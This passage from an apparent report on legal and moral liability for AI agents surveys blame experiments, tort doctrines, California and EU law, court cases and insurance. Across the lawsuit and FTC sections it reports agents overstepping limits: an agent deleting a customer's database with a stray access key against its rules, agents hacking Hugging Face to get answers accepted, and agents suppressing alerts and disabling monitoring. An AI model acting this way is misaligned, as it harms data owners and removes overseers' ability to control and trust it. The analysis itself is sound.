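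This explanation doesn't resolve every conflict. Carro and Lagnado cite a 2021 experiment by Franklin, Awad and Lagnado in which people blamed automated cars more than human drivers. Two of its authors had each worked on one of the studies that found more blame for humans, and it also concerned road accidents. Neither the research group nor the general kind of harm therefore explains the opposite result.

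Experiments on job titles for AI have also produced contradictory results. Fortune (2026) describes an experiment by the consultancy BCG in which more than 1,200 human resources and finance professionals checked a document containing errors. Those who thought an AI "employee" had written it found fewer errors and were more willing to blame the AI instead of themselves. But in *Falling out with AI-buddies*, consumers who saw an assistant as a partner rather than a servant blamed themselves more when it failed. People may feel that they share responsibility for a partner's failure but that an employee is responsible for its own duties. The particular role could therefore matter more than how human the AI sounds, though neither experiment tested this explanation.

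Culture might account for some of the disagreement, but these experiments can't show whether it does. Awad, Hou and their colleagues recruited Americans, and Carro and Lagnado recruited in only two countries, both English-speaking.

### Mock jurors and a deleted server

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, gave 199 Americans two of four stories each and asked them to divide the fault as jurors would. One story closely resembles the loss of the clinics' records. An electronics seller shares a server with a restaurant owner, doesn't label the files and ignores two emails recommending backups. The restaurant owner gives an AI the password and asks it to fix a slow website. The AI finds the server full, assumes that old orders are useless and deletes them, which costs the seller $100,000.

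About 36% of participants gave the AI some of the fault in at least one story. Nguyen and colleagues then told everyone that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again, leaving out the AI. Three participants who had first given identical answers to a story about a leaked manuscript each responded differently.

| | Victim | AI company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
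| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Company takes all of the AI's share | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Everyone's share grows in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Victim and user take more than that | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Nguyen and colleagues call it "leakage" when the AI's share of the blame ends up with the victim or the user. Measured against a baseline in which the company takes the AI's whole share, blame leaked in 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI. Using that baseline assumes the company ought to inherit all of the AI's blame, which is a legal and moral position. Measured against a baseline in which the other parties' shares grow in proportion, blame leaked in 27%. The lower figure is better evidence that people actively shift blame toward victims and users, but some of the changes may just be second thoughts, because no comparison group divided the fault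 twice without the new instruction.

In the server story, respondents assigned the seller 41% of the fault on average, even though he was the one who lost the data. He had been careless, much as PocketOS was in keeping no recent backup elsewhere. The result suggests that jurors would look closely at the precautions taken by a business suing over a deleted database.

Participants who blamed the AI were not noticeably more inclined to see minds in the AI systems they use every day (the correlations were about 0.1). This doesn't directly contradict Joo, because Nguyen and colleagues asked about everyday systems, not the AI in the story. Some participants blamed the AI for carelessness without mentioning feelings or awareness, and one gave it 65% because it had deleted important data "without checking with anyone first".

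Finally, the researchers explained how the percentages would affect compensation. Some participants learned, for example, that a victim with half the fault or more would get nothing. One then lowered the victim's share from 50% to 49% without changing the reasons given. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed such a threshold, compared with 3 of 131 from participants who had not been told of one. These mock jurors were all university graduates who decided alone after reading a paragraph, whereas real jurors hear from lawyers and deliberate together.

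### "Rogue" agents and public opinion

Railway's chief executive blamed a "rogue customer AI" for the loss of PocketOS's database. None of these experiments varied the word "rogue", but Carro and Lagnado's results hint at its effect, because their study included an AI that decides by itself to seek power, which is close to what most people would call rogue. Participants blamed the user much less when the AI, rather than the user, chose to hack, but making the AI power-seeking as well changed almost nothing. A company may therefore gain more by persuading people that the agent chose the method than by giving it a sinister label.

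Companies might also receive less blame when the supply chain is complicated. In an experiment unrelated to AI, Knight and Goldstein (2026, *Ambiguous Actorhood*) found that people blame a company less for wrongdoing when its business is split among several organisations, although blame remained high in every version. Four companies contributed to the loss at PocketOS, so each may have seemed less to blame than a single company would have.

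After the break-ins during security tests, YouGov asked Britons who bears the most responsibility for such incidents. Most (56%) chose the company that "built and deployed" the system, while 14% chose individual researchers or engineers, 8% chose government, and 7% chose the company whose systems the AI had entered. The poll suggests that voters would support action against AI companies, and 64% wanted them to be legally liable for damage. It is less useful for disputes between companies, because its most common answer combines the developer and the operator. The published answers include neither the AI nor an evaluator such as Irregular.

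None of the experiments varied whether a person had approved the agent's action or who had misconfigured its environment, although both questions were central to the dispute over Kiro. Researchers could easily write a vignette that changed only the engineer's permissions or only the missing second approval.

Predicting perfectly whom the public will blame would not settle who deserves blame. In the earlier version of Awad and colleagues' paper, participants put some blame on people riding in fully automated cars, who had no part in the driving. Nyilasy and colleagues' participants accepted extra responsibility for a mistake that nothing in the story connected to them. Under Porter and colleagues' conditions, neither the passenger nor the employee is blameworthy on those facts alone.

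## Law: how statutes, courts and regulators assign liability

A court can make somebody pay for the clinics' lost records without deciding who is morally to blame. It needs only a defendant who meets the conditions for liability. That defendant is always a human being or an organisation, because no legal system treats an AI system as a person. The clinics could sue for breach of contract. They could also argue that somebody was careless, that the agent was a defective product, or that the records company is liable for its agent as an employer is for an employee. Courts have decided few cases about AI agents, so lawyers mostly have to extend rules that judges developed for people and ordinary goods.

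### Negligence

To win in negligence, the clinics must show that somebody breached a duty of care and so caused their loss. Breach depends on what a reasonable company would have done, and there was little established practice for companies that gave agents access to live systems. Evidence that its competitors took no more care would help the records company, but it wouldn't settle the matter. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tugs carried radios at the time.

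The defendant usually only needs to have been able to foresee the general kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. The unpredictability of agents is therefore less of an obstacle to liability than Matthias's argument implies. For example, a company that leaves a powerful access key where an agent can read it can foresee damage to the systems the key gives access to.

Causation is harder to prove. The clinics have to show that reasonable care would more likely than not have prevented the loss. Suppose they complain that the company had no approval step. If the engineer would probably have approved a request to clear "the test volume", the missing step did not legally cause the loss, and the clinics need to point to another failure, such as the lack of a backup.

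Even if the clinics prove that the laboratory that trained the model was careless, they might recover nothing from it. Many common-law courts do not allow negligence claims between strangers for purely financial losses, and it is unsettled whether deleted data counts as damaged property.

Some legal rules also depend on what the wrongdoer intended or knew. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that companies could escape such rules by using AI programs, which do not have intentions as people do. To prevent this, they propose that the law either presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or ignore intention and hold the people who design, maintain and use the program to a standard of reasonable care. They add that replacing a human agent with an AI one should not lower anyone's duty of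 care. For instance, a company whose AI manages clients' money would owe them the same loyalty and care as a human adviser would.

Under this proposal, a court would ask whether Anthropic and Irregular had taken reasonable care in training the model and sealing the test. It would not have to decide whether Mythos 5 believed its targets were real, a question that occupied Anthropic's investigators for weeks. The SEC took much the same approach when it held Knight Capital responsible for its controls.

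Where the law requires recklessness or knowledge from a human wrongdoer, Ayres and Balkin would require only unreasonable conduct from those behind an AI program, so a company could be liable for its agent in circumstances where a human would not be. They argue that the stricter tests exist to protect human liberty. A speaker who fears being sued may keep quiet, but a program has no such fear, although the people who build and use it may. Ayres and Balkin develop their argument for defamation and copyright, where they have to consider the rights of people who want to receive speech. The argument is easier to accept for deleted databases, because people have little liberty interest in accidentally destroying someone else's records.

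### Product liability

Under US law, a product can be defective in its manufacture, its design or its warnings. Ayres and Balkin consider defective design the best analogy for a badly trained AI program. Courts often judge design by comparing the product's risks with its usefulness, and typically expect the victim to identify a safer design that the maker could reasonably have used.

The clinics would therefore need to show that the laboratory could have trained a model less likely to use a stray key, without unreasonable expense or loss of usefulness. Outsiders can rarely show this because they can't retrain the model. Mythos 5 is an unusual case because a victim's lawyer could point to an alternative version that Anthropic trained but did not release. Anthropic could argue that the released version's greater usefulness outweighed the risk as the company understood it at the time.

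One company might train a product's underlying model, another adapt it and a third sell it as a service. Ayres and Balkin would give each company duties that depend on its role, including testing the system, warning about its risks and keeping it updated. They also hold that a warning does not excuse a careless design. This matters for agents because a developer can easily publish a sentence advising customers to supervise its agent.

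Whether software counts as a product is not always clear, and US courts have often treated it as a service. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the maker of Character.AI, a chatbot app, to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. In much of the country, the law is still unsettled for models that customers use over the internet and adapt with their own instructions.

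### An employer's liability

An employer has to pay for wrongs its employees commit within the scope of their work, even if the employer took every precaution. Lawyers call this rule *respondeat superior*. If a human engineer at the records company had carelessly deleted the volume, the clinics would have to prove only that she was careless and was doing her job, not that the company had trained or supervised her badly.

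The rule does not straightforwardly extend to software. The Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of US common law, specifies that a computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains that a legal agent is someone who agrees to act on another's behalf and under that person's control. Software cannot agree to anything. The paper uses agency law as a list of harms that designers of AI agents should avoid, rather than applying it directly to AI agents.

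Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) also uses agency law to analyse the problem. According to the review *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), Kolt identifies three difficulties: it is hard to determine what an AI agent knows and ought to disclose, the limits of its authority may be unclear, and it may fail to act in its principal's interest. Scholars disagree about whether agency law could ever apply. Shawn Bayern, whom Kolt quotes, thinks it "needlessly complicates the law's response to unexpected action by algorithms". Kolt suggests that the disagreement might be one of degree, and that the case for agency law is stronger when the system is more autonomous.

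Anat Lior goes further, according to the same review, and argues for strict liability modelled on an employer's. Under her approach, several principals, such as a developer and a deployer, could be jointly liable. The clinics would then not have to work out which company's mistake mattered most. The companies would still have to divide the damages between themselves, but they would have logs that the clinics lack.

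Even if courts extend the employer's rule to AI agents by analogy, two of its elements will be hard to apply. First, the employee must have committed a wrong. Under Ayres and Balkin's objective standard, a court could resolve this by asking whether a reasonable human engineer would have used the key. Second, the employee must have been acting within the scope of employment. An employer can be liable for acts it expressly forbade, but generally not if the employee was pursuing her own purposes. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had written that the attack was outside their task, but they carried it out to get their answers accepted. To hold OpenAI liable, a court would probably have to decide that this served OpenAI's purposes in some sense, so liability would again depend on a purpose that only the agents had.

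In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose a list of factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. They argue that attributing the conduct to people or companies can achieve what supporters of legal personhood want without giving the system any legal status.

### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi suggested in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that liability should fall on whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply. A related test from a 1947 US decision by Judge Learned Hand compares the cost of a precaution with the expected loss it would prevent:

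expected loss = probability of the loss × size of the loss

Suppose an operator has a 2% chance each year of losing 1,000,000 because its agent deletes live data. The expected loss is 20,000 a year. A confirmation step would cost the operator 5,000 a year, and retraining the model would cost the developer 200,000 a year. Assume for now that either measure prevents the loss completely.

If only one operator uses the model, the confirmation step saves 15,000 a year, while retraining would cost ten times the loss it prevents. The operator should pay for the accident if it skips the step. But retraining costs the same however many customers use the model.

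| Operators | Expected loss per year | Confirmation steps for all | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 5,000 | 200,000 |
| 10 | 200,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| 40 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| 1,000 | 20,000,000 | 5,000,000 | 200,000 |

Retraining pays for itself once there are ten operators, but confirmation steps are cheaper until there are 40. With 1,000 operators, retraining costs 200 per operator and a confirmation step costs 5,000, so liability should fall on the developer.

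The answer changes again if the measures are imperfect. With 1,000 operators, retraining has to prevent more than 76% of losses to beat a perfect confirmation step. Confirmation steps are imperfect too, because people click through them. Suppose retraining prevents half of all losses and a confirmation step prevents 80% of the rest.

| Measures taken | Cost of measures | Remaining losses | Total |
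|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20,000,000 | 20,000,000 |
| Retraining | 200,000 | 10,000,000 | 10,200,000 |
| Confirmation steps | 5,000,000 | 4,000,000 | 9,000,000 |
| Both | 5,200,000 | 2,000,000 | 7,200,000 |

Here the cheapest result requires both parties to act, so a rule that puts the whole loss on one may give the other too little reason to take care. Negligence law can instead expect reasonable care from each and divide the loss if both fall short. But the court then needs to know roughly how well each measure works, and outsiders often cannot find out how much retraining would have helped.

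The parties could in principle reach the right result by themselves. If operators had to bear the losses, each would pay 200 more for a safer model to avoid spending 5,000 on a confirmation step, provided they could tell which model was safer. The clinics are in a worse position because they buy neither the model nor the confirmation step, and so have no part in the bargain.

The party that can prevent the harm most cheaply may also be a third company, which a comparison of only the developer and the operator would leave out. Railway protected all its customers from sudden deletions by adding a delay to one part of its interface. That was probably cheaper than having every customer search its files for stray tokens, and much cheaper than training every model never to use one.

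### Catastrophes too large to insure

Ordinary damages deter a company only up to the amount it can pay. If a disaster would cost far more than the company is worth, liability for it deters the company no more than the prospect of bankruptcy does. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts correct for this before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system causes a smaller harm in a way that could have been catastrophic, the court would add punitive damages to account for the catastrophe that was possible.

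Suppose a system has a 1% chance each year of causing a loss of $1 million, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a similar but far worse accident that costs $10 trillion. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $100 million a year. To make the developer take that cost into account, a court would have to add

$100 million / 0.01 = $10 billion

to the damages whenever the smaller loss occurs. Weil would also hold developers of some advanced systems liable without proof of carelessness, and would require them to carry insurance.

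The reasoning is sound if the numbers are right, but a court has little chance of getting them right. If the risk of catastrophe were really one in a million, the correct addition would be $1 billion. A court has no record of past catastrophes to help it choose between these figures, and expert witnesses would disagree by much more than a factor of ten.

Existing US law is another obstacle. Punitive damages traditionally require malice or recklessness, a requirement that Weil acknowledges would have to change. The Supreme Court has also held that few punitive awards above nine times the ordinary damages are constitutional, and that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the case. The award in the example would be 10,000 times the ordinary damages and would be based on people who had not been harmed.

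The proposal also depends on smaller accidents coming first. If the first serious failure is the catastrophic one, no earlier court case will have given the developer a reason to prevent it. The incidents of 2026 make this less worrying for cyberattacks, since the agents involved caused limited damage by methods that could have caused much more. They are less reassuring about dangers that rarely occur in a milder form.

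### California's ban on the autonomy defence

Since January 1, 2026, California has barred one defence in lawsuits over harm allegedly caused by AI. Under AB 316, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI may not argue that it "autonomously caused the harm" (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). The law's definition of AI includes systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs, so it covers a language-model agent but might not cover Knight Capital's router, which followed fixed rules.

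AB 316 does not make anyone liable, so the clinics would still have to prove their case under California's general rule, which makes people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. Defendants keep their other defences and may present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of any other person or entity, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill records that senators amended it in September 2025 to clarify this. The law firm Baker Botts describes the ban as "narrow but targeted".

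The records company therefore could not argue that the agent acted by itself. It could still argue that nobody could have foreseen an agent using an old key, which is a very similar argument but a permitted one. How much AB 316 changes will depend on how strictly judges separate the two. The law leaves a company without a defence if its only explanation is that the agent acted independently, but it changes very little for a company that can show it tested the agent and restricted its access.

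The law also prevents a jury from assigning a share of fault to the AI, because an AI is neither a person nor an entity that can be sued. But it does not specify who should bear the share that jurors might have assigned to the AI. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, some of that share went to the victim or the user. AB 316 allows this, because a developer may still cite the clinics' failure to keep their own copies.

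### The European Union's revised rules

The EU widened product liability with its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024. The directive explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product and treats the developers of AI systems as manufacturers. The main exception is free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A manufacturer is liable for a defect without proof of carelessness, and a contract cannot exclude that liability.

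The directive also helps victims who would struggle to prove their claims because a system is complex. If a victim presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions.

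When deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider the effect of any ability it has to learn after release. In most countries, a manufacturer can still escape liability by showing that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. That defence would be weak if the defect were an AI system's tendency to use credentials it happens to find, because developers had already described this tendency in their own publications.

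The EU's new product liability directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Until a state does so, victims generally can't rely on the directive against a private company. A model released in November 2026 stays under the 1985 rules, although a substantial later modification may bring it under the new ones.

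The directive would be of little use to the clinics, because only individuals can claim under it and it does not cover data used for professional purposes. The clinics would have to rely on their contract or on national rules about fault. A patient who suffered medically recognised psychological harm might have a claim, because the directive covers such harm.

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, including claims against companies that use AI systems. It would have given victims access to evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The EU has made it easier for individuals to sue manufacturers, but has left claims against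 careless operators largely to each country's own law.

### Two decided cases

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the best-known decision about a company's responsibility for a chatbot's mistake, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died in November 2022, and the chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after buying a ticket. Another page of the site explained that they had to apply before travelling, and Air Canada refused the refund.

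Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also saw no reason why Moffatt should have checked one part of the site against another. The tribunal reached much the same result as AB 316 by applying the ordinary rules on careless statements. Its decisions don't bind other courts. A customer who relies on wrong information also has a simpler case than a stranger whose data an agent has deleted.

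In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury had to divide responsibility for a fatal crash between the driver and Tesla. George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot switched on in Key Largo, Florida, in 2019 when he dropped his phone. While he was reaching for it, the car ran through the end of a road and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla blamed McGee, who had his foot on the accelerator. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for.

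In August 2025, a federal jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%.

| Part of the award | Amount | Tesla's share |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | $129 million | $43 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | $329 million | $243 million |

Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

Awad and colleagues had predicted that juries would be too lenient with carmakers when the driver also makes a mistake. This jury assigned the driver twice as much responsibility as Tesla, but the punitive damages left Tesla owing most of the damages overall. One verdict can't test the prediction. Autopilot also differs from a coding agent, which chooses its own methods. But the case shows that a victim can establish a company's liability even when a human was plainly careless, so an engineer's approval of a bad command would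 not necessarily shield the company that built the agent.

### California v. OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued two OpenAI entities on November 16, 2026, mainly over the attack on Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) identifies them as the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. No court has ruled on the allegations.

Bonta claims that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He alleges that the company misled the public about its safety practices, and that it acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but publicly disclosed only 27. He also claims that the company's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning that it interferes with rights shared by a community or a large number of people.

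Bonta's office calls the attack foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it "knew to be dangerous in a flawed and exploitable testing environment" (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The complaint also alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from models during experiments, ignored signs that agents had escaped, and obstructed the state's investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than public material. Bonta also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

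The state wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and end the nuisance. It also seeks restitution, the surrender of any profits from the violations, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

The size of the penalty depends almost entirely on how the court counts violations. If it counted 80 incidents once for each of the two defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. But California courts have sometimes counted a misleading statement once for every person who received it. Counted that way, a statement that reached a million readers would carry a penalty of $2.5 billion per defendant. The alleged deception may therefore lead to a larger penalty than the attack itself.

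The deception claim is also simpler because it concerns what OpenAI told the public, so the state doesn't have to establish what the agents understood or why they attacked. The nuisance claim is more ambitious. California courts have accepted broad nuisance claims before, and in 2017 an appeals court largely upheld a ruling that paint companies had to pay to address lead paint in older homes. Courts elsewhere have been more reluctant. Oklahoma's highest court, for example, rejected a nuisance claim against an opioid manufacturer in 2021. OpenAI can also argue that one attack on one company did not interfere with a right that the public shares. According to Boone, Bonta's answer is that the company's practices put critical infrastructure and the public at risk.

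OpenAI replies that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. It points to the technical report it published, the outside investigation it commissioned, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour. It says it will continue to cooperate with Bonta's office. The first argument resembles the tugboat owners' defence in *The T.J. Hooper*, but a problem shared by a whole industry can still be one that the industry should have fixed. The improvements are relevant to whether a court needs to order further changes. Because they came after the attack, they are a weaker answer to the claim that OpenAI should have prevented it.

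Hugging Face isn't a plaintiff, so the case will not settle what one company owes another when its AI agents enter the other's systems. Other states are also interested in the attack, including Alabama, whose attorney general announced a subpoena to OpenAI in August (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

### The Federal Trade Commission and the problem of intent

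The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has rejected the idea that an AI agent can be responsible. At a Reuters event in Austin on September 25, 2026, the chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said he would keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools", as Brinsa (2026) reports in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*. He argued that people don't treat a tool as the problem when it carries out an order. He also said that when companies had claimed a system had escaped human control, records later showed that it had done what it was told.

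That last claim does not fit the known incidents well. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote that they had no authority to do so, and Replit's agent had received eleven warnings not to change anything. But Ferguson's conclusion doesn't depend on that claim. As Brinsa points out, the agent that deleted PocketOS's data broke its written rules but used only access that people had left available to it. A company can be responsible for that access whether or not the agent followed its instructions.

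Ferguson's remarks are not law, and he had earlier taken a narrower view of liability than they might suggest. In 2024, he dissented when the commission acted against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. He argued that a company is not liable for customers' possible misuse of its product unless it knows or has reason to know that they will misuse it. The commission set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025. Together, the dissent and the Austin remarks suggest that he would pursue companies for what they did and knew, rather than merely for building a capable system.

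Shortly after the event, news outlets reported that the FTC had opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR, according to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*. He expects companies will need logs showing who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and which limits applied. The same records would have settled much of the dispute between Amazon and the Financial Times over Kiro.

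Hacking law may be harder to apply to these cases than consumer law. Zweifel-Keegan reports Senate subcommittee testimony on this by Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to someone who intentionally accesses a computer without permission. A human who entered Hugging Face's systems as the agents did could have gone to prison, but the agents are not people, and OpenAI's staff did not intend to enter those systems.

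Ayres and Balkin's proposals could close this gap, either by presuming an intention or by requiring only reasonable care. That seems fair for awarding damages, but it is much less fair for a criminal conviction, since it would punish an engineer for a crime of intent when her mistake was to leave a network connection open.

### Contracts and insurance

Developers and operators can agree by contract how to divide losses before any harm occurs. Software suppliers commonly limit their liability to the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. They may also require an indemnity, which is a promise by the customer to cover claims by outsiders. Large customers can often negotiate better terms, but a small business usually has to accept the supplier's.

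Such a limit can undo the effect of putting liability on the cheapest preventer. In the example with 1,000 operators, about 20 suffer a loss of 1,000,000 each year, and retraining costs the developer 200,000. Suppose each operator pays 3,000 a year in fees and can recover no more than that. The developer then expects to pay 60,000 a year in damages, so letting the accidents happen is cheaper than retraining the model. The limit would have to be at least 10,000 per operator to change this. Competition might still push the developer to retrain, but only if customers could see that its model was less safe than others.

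A liability limit in the contract between developer and operator does not bind the clinics, who never agreed to it. If the clinics have a valid claim, they can sue the developer for their full loss. Under an indemnity, the records company would then have to repay the developer, but if the company could not pay, the developer would bear the cost.

An operator's insurance may not cover harm caused by its AI agent. Standard US policies for general business liability have long excluded most losses of electronic data, so companies buy separate cover for cyberattacks and computer failures. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard wording many US insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm arising from generative AI. The insurer W.R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for several types of policy, which applies to almost any use of AI. An operator could therefore be liable for its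 agent, prevented by contract from recovering much from the developer, and uninsured for the loss. A small operator may then be unable to pay, leaving a victim who wins in court with nothing.

Insurers also sell cover designed for AI failures. They can use it to encourage precautions, for example by charging less to companies that keep separate backups. To set a fair price, though, an insurer needs to know how often agents cause losses, and public records don't show this. The insurer also has to consider accidents that happen together. It can plan for 20 separate losses of 1,000,000 in a year, but if a faulty update made the same model delete live data at all 1,000 operators it covers on one day, the claims would total a billion.
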